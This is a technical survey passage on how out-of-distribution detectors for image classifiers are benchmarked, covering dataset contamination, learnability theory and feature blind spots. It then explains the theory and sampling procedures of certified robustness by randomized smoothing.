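A published AUROC measures how one detector performs on one trained network with one set of unfamiliar images. How well it predicts performance on other unfamiliar images depends on how the testers chose the network, the settings and the images, and on whether the images were really unfamiliar.

### Setting up the test

Most detectors have settings to choose, and some also train on outliers. The outliers used for training, choosing settings and the final test should share no classes. If a developer tries twenty settings on the test outliers and reports the best result, the figure will probably be too high.

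OpenOOD v1.5 uses separate outliers for training, tuning and testing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the previous version the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification. Tuning also affects scores. ODIN easily beat MSP when its developers tuned it on images from each test set. When OpenOOD tuned it on separate outliers, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below MSP's 88.0%. The two comparisons also used different networks and test sets, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal.

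Near-OOD and far-OOD results need separate scores, because an average can hide the fact that a detector works only on easy images. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects. The far-OOD sets are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-100 comes from the same web collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector cannot succeed on it merely by detecting differences in picture style. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because they overlapped with the known classes. They also left out two older test sets whose resizing artefacts made detection trivial.

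Retraining a network from a different random start changes its features and therefore the AUROC. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis score and 0.3 for MSP. The energy score averaged 87.6% and MSP 88.0%, a gap too small to rank them on three runs. The ImageNet results in OpenOOD come from single networks, so small gaps there are even harder to interpret.

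### Results on OpenOOD and since

The table gives AUROC for some of the roughly 40 methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
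| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the worst of these on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. LogitNorm leads on CIFAR-10 but scores below MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. A developer who picked a detector by its CIFAR-10 scores would therefore choose badly for ImageNet. The highest near-OOD score on ImageNet, 82.2%, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends distorted copies of each image and was not designed for detection.

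Zhang and colleagues also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set. The near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than 10 points. Many detectors would reject a blurry photo of a dog along with the unknown objects. An operator who wants the classifier to handle such images should use the full-spectrum figures.

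More recent methods have made most of their progress on far-OOD images. Wu and colleagues tested DCAC, their method for learning from the test stream, on a ResNet-50. These are the FPR95 results:

| Detector | Four far-OOD sets, average | NINCO | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.8% | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| ASH-S with DCAC | 16.3% | 63.4% | 70.0% |

OpenOOD uses NINCO and SSB-hard as its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. From MSP to the newest method, error fell by 48.5 points on far-OOD data but by only 12.6 points on NINCO.

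### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

Some of the remaining error arises because OOD test sets contain in-distribution objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet, looking for objects from its thousand classes. Some sets included whole classes that overlap with ImageNet, such as "hayfield", which ImageNet covers with "hay". Other images contained an object from an ImageNet class by chance, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky".

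This contamination limits the score of even an ideal detector. Suppose a detector rejects every truly unfamiliar image and treats the hidden ID images like any other ID images. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its measured FPR95 is 0.95 times the hidden images' share of the OOD test set. Its AUROC is 100% minus half that share, because a hidden ID image outranks an ordinary one half the time.

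| OOD set | Images with a known object | Ideal detector's FPR95 | Ideal detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 57% | 70% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54% | 72% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 40% | 79% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24% | 87% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19% | 90% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5% | 98% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2% | 99% |

Published detectors already have FPR95s below some of these limits. On Places, one of Wu and colleagues' four far-OOD sets, ASH-S with DCAC had an FPR95 of 29.2%. A detector can get below the 57% limit on Places only by rejecting many images that contain known objects. Rejecting these images may be understandable, since the objects are often small or partly hidden, but the benchmark counts every such rejection as a success.

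The distortion also penalises better classifiers. In a picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected it, which counted as correct. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, FPR95 on a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage.

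Researchers still use contaminated sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reject it for the further reason that its creators selected images that fooled MSP on a ResNet-50, which biases it against that combination.

### NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a dataset of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They excluded any image that fitted even one of the names for an ImageNet class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one of ImageNet's class names is "orangutan", although the Latin name for that class refers only to the Bornean species.

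Results for each class show failures that an average would hide. The best detector overall was the Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. The seals can be distinguished, since a transformer trained to name all the ImageNet-21K classes recognised 92% of them as fur seals.

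NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images that any detector should reject. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, both ViM and the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image. Each score failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A broken or covered camera can produce plain images like these, so the tests are worth running even on a detector with an excellent AUROC.

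NINCO draws mostly on sources outside ImageNet, so its pictures may differ from ImageNet's in style as well as content. Yang and colleagues designed ImageNet-OOD to limit such differences by taking images from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with the thousand-class version. They removed every known class and all broader and narrower ones, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class ice cream. They also removed all living things, because the catalogue sorts them inconsistently. They then spent 20 hours selecting 637 classes that people can distinguish from the known ones, and six hours reviewing the images.

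ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images, so one person checking them all in six hours would have less than a second for each, and some known objects may remain. NINCO is cleaner but smaller, and more than half of its classes are species, which ImageNet-OOD excludes, so a detector that does well on both has passed two rather different tests.

Yang and colleagues tested detectors on new classes from ImageNet-OOD and on artistic renderings of known classes from ImageNet-R. To compare the two at the same visual distance, they grouped the images by distance to the nearest ImageNet photograph, measured by a separate network. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renderings more readily than the new classes. Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, the newer methods barely improved on MSP at finding new classes.

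### The case against classifier-based detection

Li and colleagues argue that cleaner test sets and better scoring formulas can't fix detectors based on an ordinary classifier. In their view, feature scores measure how unusual an input's features are and logit scores measure how uncertain its label is, but neither measures whether the input is OOD.

Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of four ImageNet networks contain for telling ID from OOD images. For each network, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. Unlike an ordinary detector, the oracle sees OOD images during training. Li and colleagues treat its error, measured as 100% minus its AUROC, as error that no feature score can remove. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

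A small experiment shows an extreme case of feature overlap. A ResNet-18 trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Uninformative features can also obscure those that distinguish the groups. Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to select the principal components that worked best for each OOD set, which improved the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the best components for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. A developer cannot make this selection without knowing which unfamiliar images will arrive.

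Logit scores can mistake ID inputs for OOD ones and OOD inputs for ID ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes their labels uncertain even though the pictures are ID. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks also gave confident labels to unfamiliar images, which led to an average FPR95 of 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy, across 14 networks and three OOD sets. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, every logit score had an FPR95 of at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions.

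Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies:

- **Larger networks.** The biggest was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle.
- **Combined scores.** Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.
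- **An extra class.** A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", correctly rejected bottles and cans. It failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Uncertain weights.** With a distribution over the last layer's weights, detection got worse as the training set grew, because more data makes the weights more certain.
- **Outlier exposure.** It improved detection on most new classes, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes.
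- **Density models.** If ID data follow a standard bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data one centred on 2, the correct density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong density, centred far below 0, gives 92.1%, because it ranks inputs from low to high.

The accuracy loss from outlier exposure matters most to an operator who also expects new cameras or bad weather. Its size may depend on the outliers, which were downscaled ImageNet pictures. Two of the three covariate-shifted test sets also contain such pictures, and the network may have learned to give low confidence to any image that resembles them. In OpenOOD, outlier exposure with the same outliers lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images only from 95.1% to 94.6%, so most of the loss would not have shown up in a test without covariate shift.

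### How far the criticism reaches

A detector can be useful without identifying the source of an input. Many operators want to stop wrong labels, whatever causes them, a goal that Yang and colleagues call failure detection. Label uncertainty is directly relevant to this goal. For example, it makes sense to reject an ambiguous photograph of a known class, because the classifier may well mislabel it. Yang and colleagues cite four studies that all found no modern detector better than MSP at failure detection. In their own experiments, newer detectors scored better on older benchmarks by accepting more of the misclassified ID images, which a failure detector should reject.

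This defence applies to uncertain errors but not confident ones. Every dog shown to the aeroplane–cat–truck network gets a wrong label, and the Mahalanobis score barely separates those dogs from cats. Li and colleagues' objection still holds for a system that must catch such mistakes.

Their "irreducible" estimate is also not a proven limit, because the oracle is linear. Suppose one feature is close to 0 for familiar images and, equally often, close to −3 or 3 for unfamiliar ones. A linear classifier can only rank the images by the feature's value, so its AUROC is about 50%, while distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. None of the six scores they tried in the scaling experiment beat the oracle, so the estimate may still be close to the true limit.

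One of their main examples is contaminated. They found that all the logit scores were close to chance on the "striped" class of Textures, and they attribute this to overconfidence. But Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted that pictures in this class often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so high confidence on those pictures is correct. The results on ImageNet-OOD are better evidence. Detection is also worse there for most networks, with MSP having an FPR95 of 77.4% on a ResNet-50.

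Broad pre-training weakens the objection because it encourages a network to learn more features. Li and colleagues accept this but note that networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K have already been trained on the classes in ImageNet-OOD, which sharply raises their AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a similar advantage on the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and found no substantial difference. A tester should still check the pre-training data before describing a class as new.

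Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input is under the other distribution, and the developer has never seen that distribution. Any detector therefore relies on assumptions about unfamiliar inputs, and learning theory can show which assumptions are enough.

### When detection is learnable

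Fang, Li and colleagues set up the problem formally in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). A learner sees only ID examples. At test time a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is OOD, and the learner's rule has the risk

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}},$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the share of ID inputs it rejects and $R_{\text{out}}$ the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The learner knows a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not which pair it faces. Detection is learnable if, with enough examples, the risk comes close to the best achievable for every pair in the collection.

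If the two distributions can overlap, an input in the overlap could come from either, so perfect detection is impossible. Fang and colleagues showed that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap when the learner must choose from a limited family of rules. They also showed that detection can be learnable when a gap separates the distributions and the space of possible inputs is bounded.

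*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the limit on the family of rules and relaxes the definition of learnability. Uniform learning requires a single number of examples that is enough for every pair of distributions, while non-uniform learning lets that number depend on the pair.

Their strongest negative result is that even non-uniform learning can be impossible when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Suppose the ID distribution covers a vast range of pictures and the OOD distribution always produces the same picture, which lies outside that range. After any number of examples, any picture the learner hasn't seen could be the OOD one. If the learner accepts unseen pictures, it may accept the OOD one, and if it rejects them, it rejects most new ID pictures. No learner can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$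 for all such pairs of distributions. With $\alpha = 10\%$, that bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

Further assumptions restore learnability:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size | Possible | Possible if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and one density changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has bounded size |
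| No overlap, convex ID region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, convex ID region, ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

If a gap of size $\tau$ separates the ID and OOD regions, the learner accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it covers more of the ID region as it sees more examples. A gradually changing density has a similar effect because it cannot jump from zero to a high value, so little probability lies near the boundary.

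Convexity means that any point between two ID points is also ID, so the learner can accept everything enclosed by its examples. This rule fails if nearly all the ID data lie exactly on a circle. The enclosed region then touches the circle only at the examples themselves, so the learner would reject almost every new ID point. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the circle then has probability zero.

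These results guarantee that a finite number of examples is enough, but that number may be too large to be practical. If the ID region is a cube with sides four times the gap, each example covers less than $1/2^d$ of it in $d$ dimensions. With 20 features, covering the whole cube takes more than a million examples. Nearest-neighbour scores resemble the rule for a gap, and they may work as well as they do because real images occupy much less of the space.

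The assumptions must also hold in the space where the detector works. Pictures of cats and dogs do not overlap, but their features did overlap in the network that had never learned dogs. Garov and Chaudhuri describe ImageNet and ImageNet-O as geometrically separated, but a fifth of the ImageNet-O images that Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled contained ImageNet objects.

### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

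Distance from the training data also doesn't fully predict which inputs a detector will miss. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that detectors often flag a foreign object better when it resembles the part of the image that the classifier relies on. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

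The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers trained networks to distinguish malignant from benign lesions on 25,266 pictures without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on pictures with ink or colour charts, a covariate shift that a cautious clinic might want to flag. Lesions are reddish, so red ink resembles them more than black, green or purple ink does. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

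In their full study, Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods with 3,795 combinations of settings, seven benchmarks and three network architectures. They sorted 11,355 images by the colour of the foreign object. On real skin photographs, feature-based methods had an AUROC that was on average 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colours, compared with an average drop of 1.5 points for confidence-based methods. The reported results use each method's best-performing settings, so the AUROC values themselves are probably optimistic for a clinic that has to choose settings in advance.

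Red and black marks might also differ in size or position, so the researchers recoloured the charts digitally and kept their texture. Most methods still did worse on the dissimilar colours. The researchers also changed the relevant part of the image instead of the foreign object. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added squares covering 1% of each image to the test set. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, it was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. This reversal is the best evidence that the features the classifier learned to use cause the effect.

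Industrial photographs of pills and metal nuts gave similar results, but with only 18 and 16 OOD images, so those figures carry little weight.

Feature-based methods may show this gap because of how they scale distances. Colour differences between the marks tended to fall along directions in which the training features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives such directions little weight, so a large change in colour adds little to the distance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. The researchers identified those directions from the colour charts and then tested on ink, so the correction transferred to another kind of object. However, finding the directions required examples of foreign objects. Random colour changes during training had inconsistent effects, and strong ones lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

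The missed marks can also cause errors. Accuracy fell by 20 points on pictures with purple ink and by 9 points with black ink. A clinic that tested its detector only with red ink would overestimate its protection against both.

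## Certifying a class prediction by adding random noise

Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact certification methods, which analyse a network's arithmetic, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing avoids that analysis. It feeds many noisy copies of the input to an ordinary network, the base classifier, and takes the most frequent answer. This procedure defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, whose vote shares change slowly enough as the input changes for its predictions to be certified.

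### From differential privacy to the exact radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built the first certified defence that worked at the scale of ImageNet. They borrowed from differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics from a database without revealing any single record. A randomised algorithm $A$ is differentially private if, for any two databases $x$ and $x'$ that differ slightly and any set $S$ of outputs,

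$$P[A(x)\in S] \le e^{\beta}\,P[A(x')\in S] + \gamma,$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are small. Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise in the pixels or an early layer, the network's output satisfies the inequality, so a small change to the picture cannot move any class's average score by much. If the leading class has an average score of $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, the leader stays ahead whenever $p_A > e^{2\beta}p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\gamma$. On ImageNet they reached 60% certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 0.1, and ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

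That inequality describes only coarsely how much two Gaussian noise distributions overlap. Bai Li and colleagues soon used information theory to prove a larger radius, and Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius that the class probabilities alone can justify. If the leading class has a probability of 99% under noise and the runner-up 1%, the privacy argument certifies a radius of about $0.55\sigma$, the information-theoretic argument about $1.91\sigma$, and the exact one about $2.33\sigma$. All three certificates are correct, but the privacy argument's radius is less than a quarter of the largest.

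### The smoothing theorem

Let $f$ be the base classifier, which returns one class for any input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose under Gaussian noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big[f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Write $p_A$ for the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2 < R$, where

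$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The runner-up cannot have more than $1-p_A$, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p)=-\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so there is a simpler one-sided radius that needs only $p_A$:

$$R \ge \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Suppose that with $\sigma=0.5$ the network classifies 80% of noisy copies as "cat", 15% as "dog" and 5% as "truck". The two-sided radius is 0.47 and the one-sided radius is 0.42. The one-sided form certifies nothing unless $p_A$ exceeds one half, but the two-sided form would still give a radius of 0.10 if the shares were 45%, 30% and 25%.

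The theorem places no conditions on $f$, which can have any architecture. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so $f$ itself may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation. For a deep network, $p_A$ and $p_B$ have to be estimated, but both formulas remain valid if a lower bound replaces $p_A$ and an upper bound replaces $p_B$.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, cat and dog. The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud centred on $x$, and $f$ labels a share $p_A$ of that cloud "cat". An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the cloud's centre to $x+\delta$. Only $p_A$ is known, so the proof has to find, among all $f$ that label that share of the original cloud "cat", the one whose cat share falls most when the cloud moves.

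Such an $f$ should say "cat" at the points that lose the most probability in the move. At a point $z$, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that the worst $f$ predicts "cat" exactly where this ratio is below some cut-off. Any other $f$ with the same $p_A$ must predict "cat" on some patch above the cut-off and "dog" on an equally probable patch below it. Swapping the two labels leaves $p_A$ unchanged and lowers the cat share of the moved cloud, so this $f$ was not the worst.

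The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta^{\top}(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies in the direction of the attack. The worst-case cat region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$:

$$\delta^{\top}(z-x) \le \sigma\,\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the centre of the original cloud, and moving the cloud brings its centre closer by $\|\delta\|_2$. The cat share after the attack is therefore at least

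$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a change of length 0.5 can lower the cat share to 61% at worst, and a change of length 0.64 can bring it down to 50%.

With more than two classes, the same argument also gives an upper bound on the probability of any other class. In the worst case, the region classified as the runner-up is a half-space in the direction of $\delta$, so shifting the input by $\delta$ raises the runner-up's probability to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The lower bound for the top class stays above this value as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$.

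$R$ is the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about $f$. For any $\delta$ longer than $R$, the half-space classifier has the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ at $x$ but a different majority class at $x+\delta$. A particular network may be much more stable than its certificate indicates. For example, suppose a classifier with one input predicts "dog" between −0.6 and 0.6 and "cat" everywhere else. At $x=0$ with $\sigma=1$, "cat" has a probability of 55% under the noise, which gives a certified radius of 0.12. But moving away from zero only lowers the probability of "dog", so the smoothed classifier predicts "cat" everywhere.

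### The same theorem as a speed limit

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof that rests on a more general fact. Let $h$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $p(x)$ be its average over noisy copies of $x$. Then

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x+\delta)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big)\right| \le \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

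This is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a function can change. In terms of probabilities, it means that $p(x+\delta)$ must lie in the range $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) \pm \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$. For example, if $p(x)=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, then $p(x+\delta)$ stays between about 78% and 96% for any change $\delta$ of length 0.25.

To recover the smoothing theorem, let $h$ be 1 where $f$ picks a given class and 0 elsewhere. After applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the class probabilities, a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the top class's value by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ and raises the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The gap therefore cannot close until $2\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ equals $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-Φ^{-1}(p_B)$, which happens at $\|\delta\|_2=R$. The same bound applies to quantities other than class probabilities, including detection scores, because $h$ can be any bounded function.

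Randomized smoothing also allows decision rules other than a majority. For example, a safety filter might block a picture whenever more than 10% of its noisy copies look unsafe. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius for any threshold $\tau$ as $\sigma\,(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. If 90% of noisy copies look unsafe, the picture stays blocked under any change smaller than $2.56\sigma$ at a threshold of 10%, compared with $1.28\sigma$ at a threshold of 50%. However, the lower threshold also makes the filter block more harmless pictures.

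Delattre and colleagues also extended the proof to attackers who both edit a caption and perturb a picture. Separate certificates for the caption and the picture do not imply a joint one, because the worst-case region depends on the combined likelihood ratio of the two changes. This matters in their setting because a harmless caption and a harmless picture can be hateful in combination.

### Predicting and certifying from samples

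Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by running the network on copies of the input with random noise added. They use one procedure to predict and another, which takes more computation, to certify.

The prediction procedure tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have split the votes for the two most frequent answers so unevenly, and it abstains if the p-value is above $\alpha$. Suppose 100 noisy copies give 65 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 5 for "truck". A fair coin would split 95 votes at least this unevenly less than once in a thousand tries, so with $\alpha=0.001$ the procedure returns "cat". With 60 votes for "cat" and 35 for "dog", the p-value is above 0.01, so the procedure abstains. It returns a class other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$.

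Certification takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a small number $n_0$ of noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most frequent class.
2. Run it on $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how many, $k$, receive that class.
3. Compute a lower bound $\underline{p_A}$ on the class's true probability with the Clopper–Pearson method. The bound is the probability at which $k$ or more votes out of $n$ would occur with a chance of exactly $\alpha$.
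4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the class with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because Clopper–Pearson assumes that the class was fixed before the count, and the most frequent class in a count is usually overrepresented. If a network chose among ten classes at random, the most frequent class in 100 copies would typically appear about 15 times, although its true probability is 10%. A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee, because a class that is not the majority will almost never pass the test in step 4. The procedure then abstains, though it might have issued a certificate if the guess had been right.

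Step 4 uses the one-sided radius, which treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to one rival class. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of it usually does, so the simplification usually reduces the certified radius only slightly.

The failure probability $\alpha$ applies to each image separately, so at $\alpha=0.001$ a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this. It converts a measured certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images to a lower bound of 48% that holds with 99.9% confidence.

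### What a unanimous vote can prove

The number of noisy copies, $n$, limits the certified radius even when the network assigns every copy the same class. In that case, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the solution of $p^n=\alpha$, so $\underline{p_A}=\alpha^{1/n}$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the bound is 0.99931. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99931)\approx 3.20$, the certified radius is 1.60 when $\sigma=0.5$. The table gives the largest possible radius for other sample sizes at the same $\alpha$ and $\sigma$.

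| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Using ten times as much computation increases the certified radius by roughly another 0.3. If $f$ predicted the same class everywhere, the true radius would be infinite, but no finite sample can prove this.

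Extra copies help much less when the network does not assign every copy to the same class. If it assigns 1% of 10,000 copies to a different class, the certified radius is about 1.11. Using 100,000 copies with the same 1% classified differently adds only about 0.04, because that percentage now limits the radius.

These ceilings explain why certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero in published results. With 100,000 noisy copies, the limit is about $3.81\sigma$, so certified accuracy is exactly zero beyond a radius of 0.95 for $\sigma=0.25$ and beyond 1.91 for $\sigma=0.5$. One entry in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists $\sigma=0.5$ as the best choice for radius 2.0, which is impossible because 2.0 exceeds the 1.91 limit. Their full results give $\sigma=1$.

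Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on their hardware. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 2,000 copies and still say that smoothing often requires too much computation to deploy.

### When the procedure abstains

Prediction needs far fewer noisy copies of an image than certification. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because the smoothed classifier was wrong about most of the images on which the procedure had abstained with 100 copies.

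An attacker can make the procedure abstain much more often. "Cat" is guaranteed to keep the majority within the certified radius, but near the edge that majority may be only 50.1%, which is too small to detect reliably with 100 samples. The attacker still cannot make the procedure return a wrong class with probability above $\alpha$.

A stricter threshold protects against this. With $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, "cat" keeps a majority within a radius of 0.64 and at least 70% of the vote within 0.38. If the true share is 70%, a classifier that samples 1,000 noisy copies will almost never abstain. An operator who needs an answer as well as a guarantee should therefore report the smaller radius.

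### Why the base classifier has to cope with noise

The theorem holds for any network, but a network that misclassifies noisy pictures will have small certified radii or certify wrong classes. The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 28, whereas the certified radii are below 2. Pictures with this much noise look very different from the clean ones in an ordinary training set. Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving the noise out of training brought certified accuracy close to zero.

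A network might also respond to unfamiliar noise by always predicting the same class. If it classified every noisy picture as a frog, every vote would be unanimous and every certificate as large as the sample size allowed. On CIFAR-10, where one test picture in ten is a frog, certified accuracy would be 10% at every radius up to that limit.

Lecuyer and colleagues, and later Cohen and colleagues, therefore trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the training images, a method called Gaussian augmentation. If $F_y(x)$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$, the training minimises the average of $-\log F_y(x+\varepsilon)$. Training with the noise level used for certification worked best. When Cohen and colleagues varied the training noise, too little seemed to do more harm than too much. The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it.

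### Training for the vote

Gaussian augmentation trains the network to classify copies of a picture with random noise added, but not noisy copies of attacked pictures. Three later methods add to this training in different ways to keep the vote stable.

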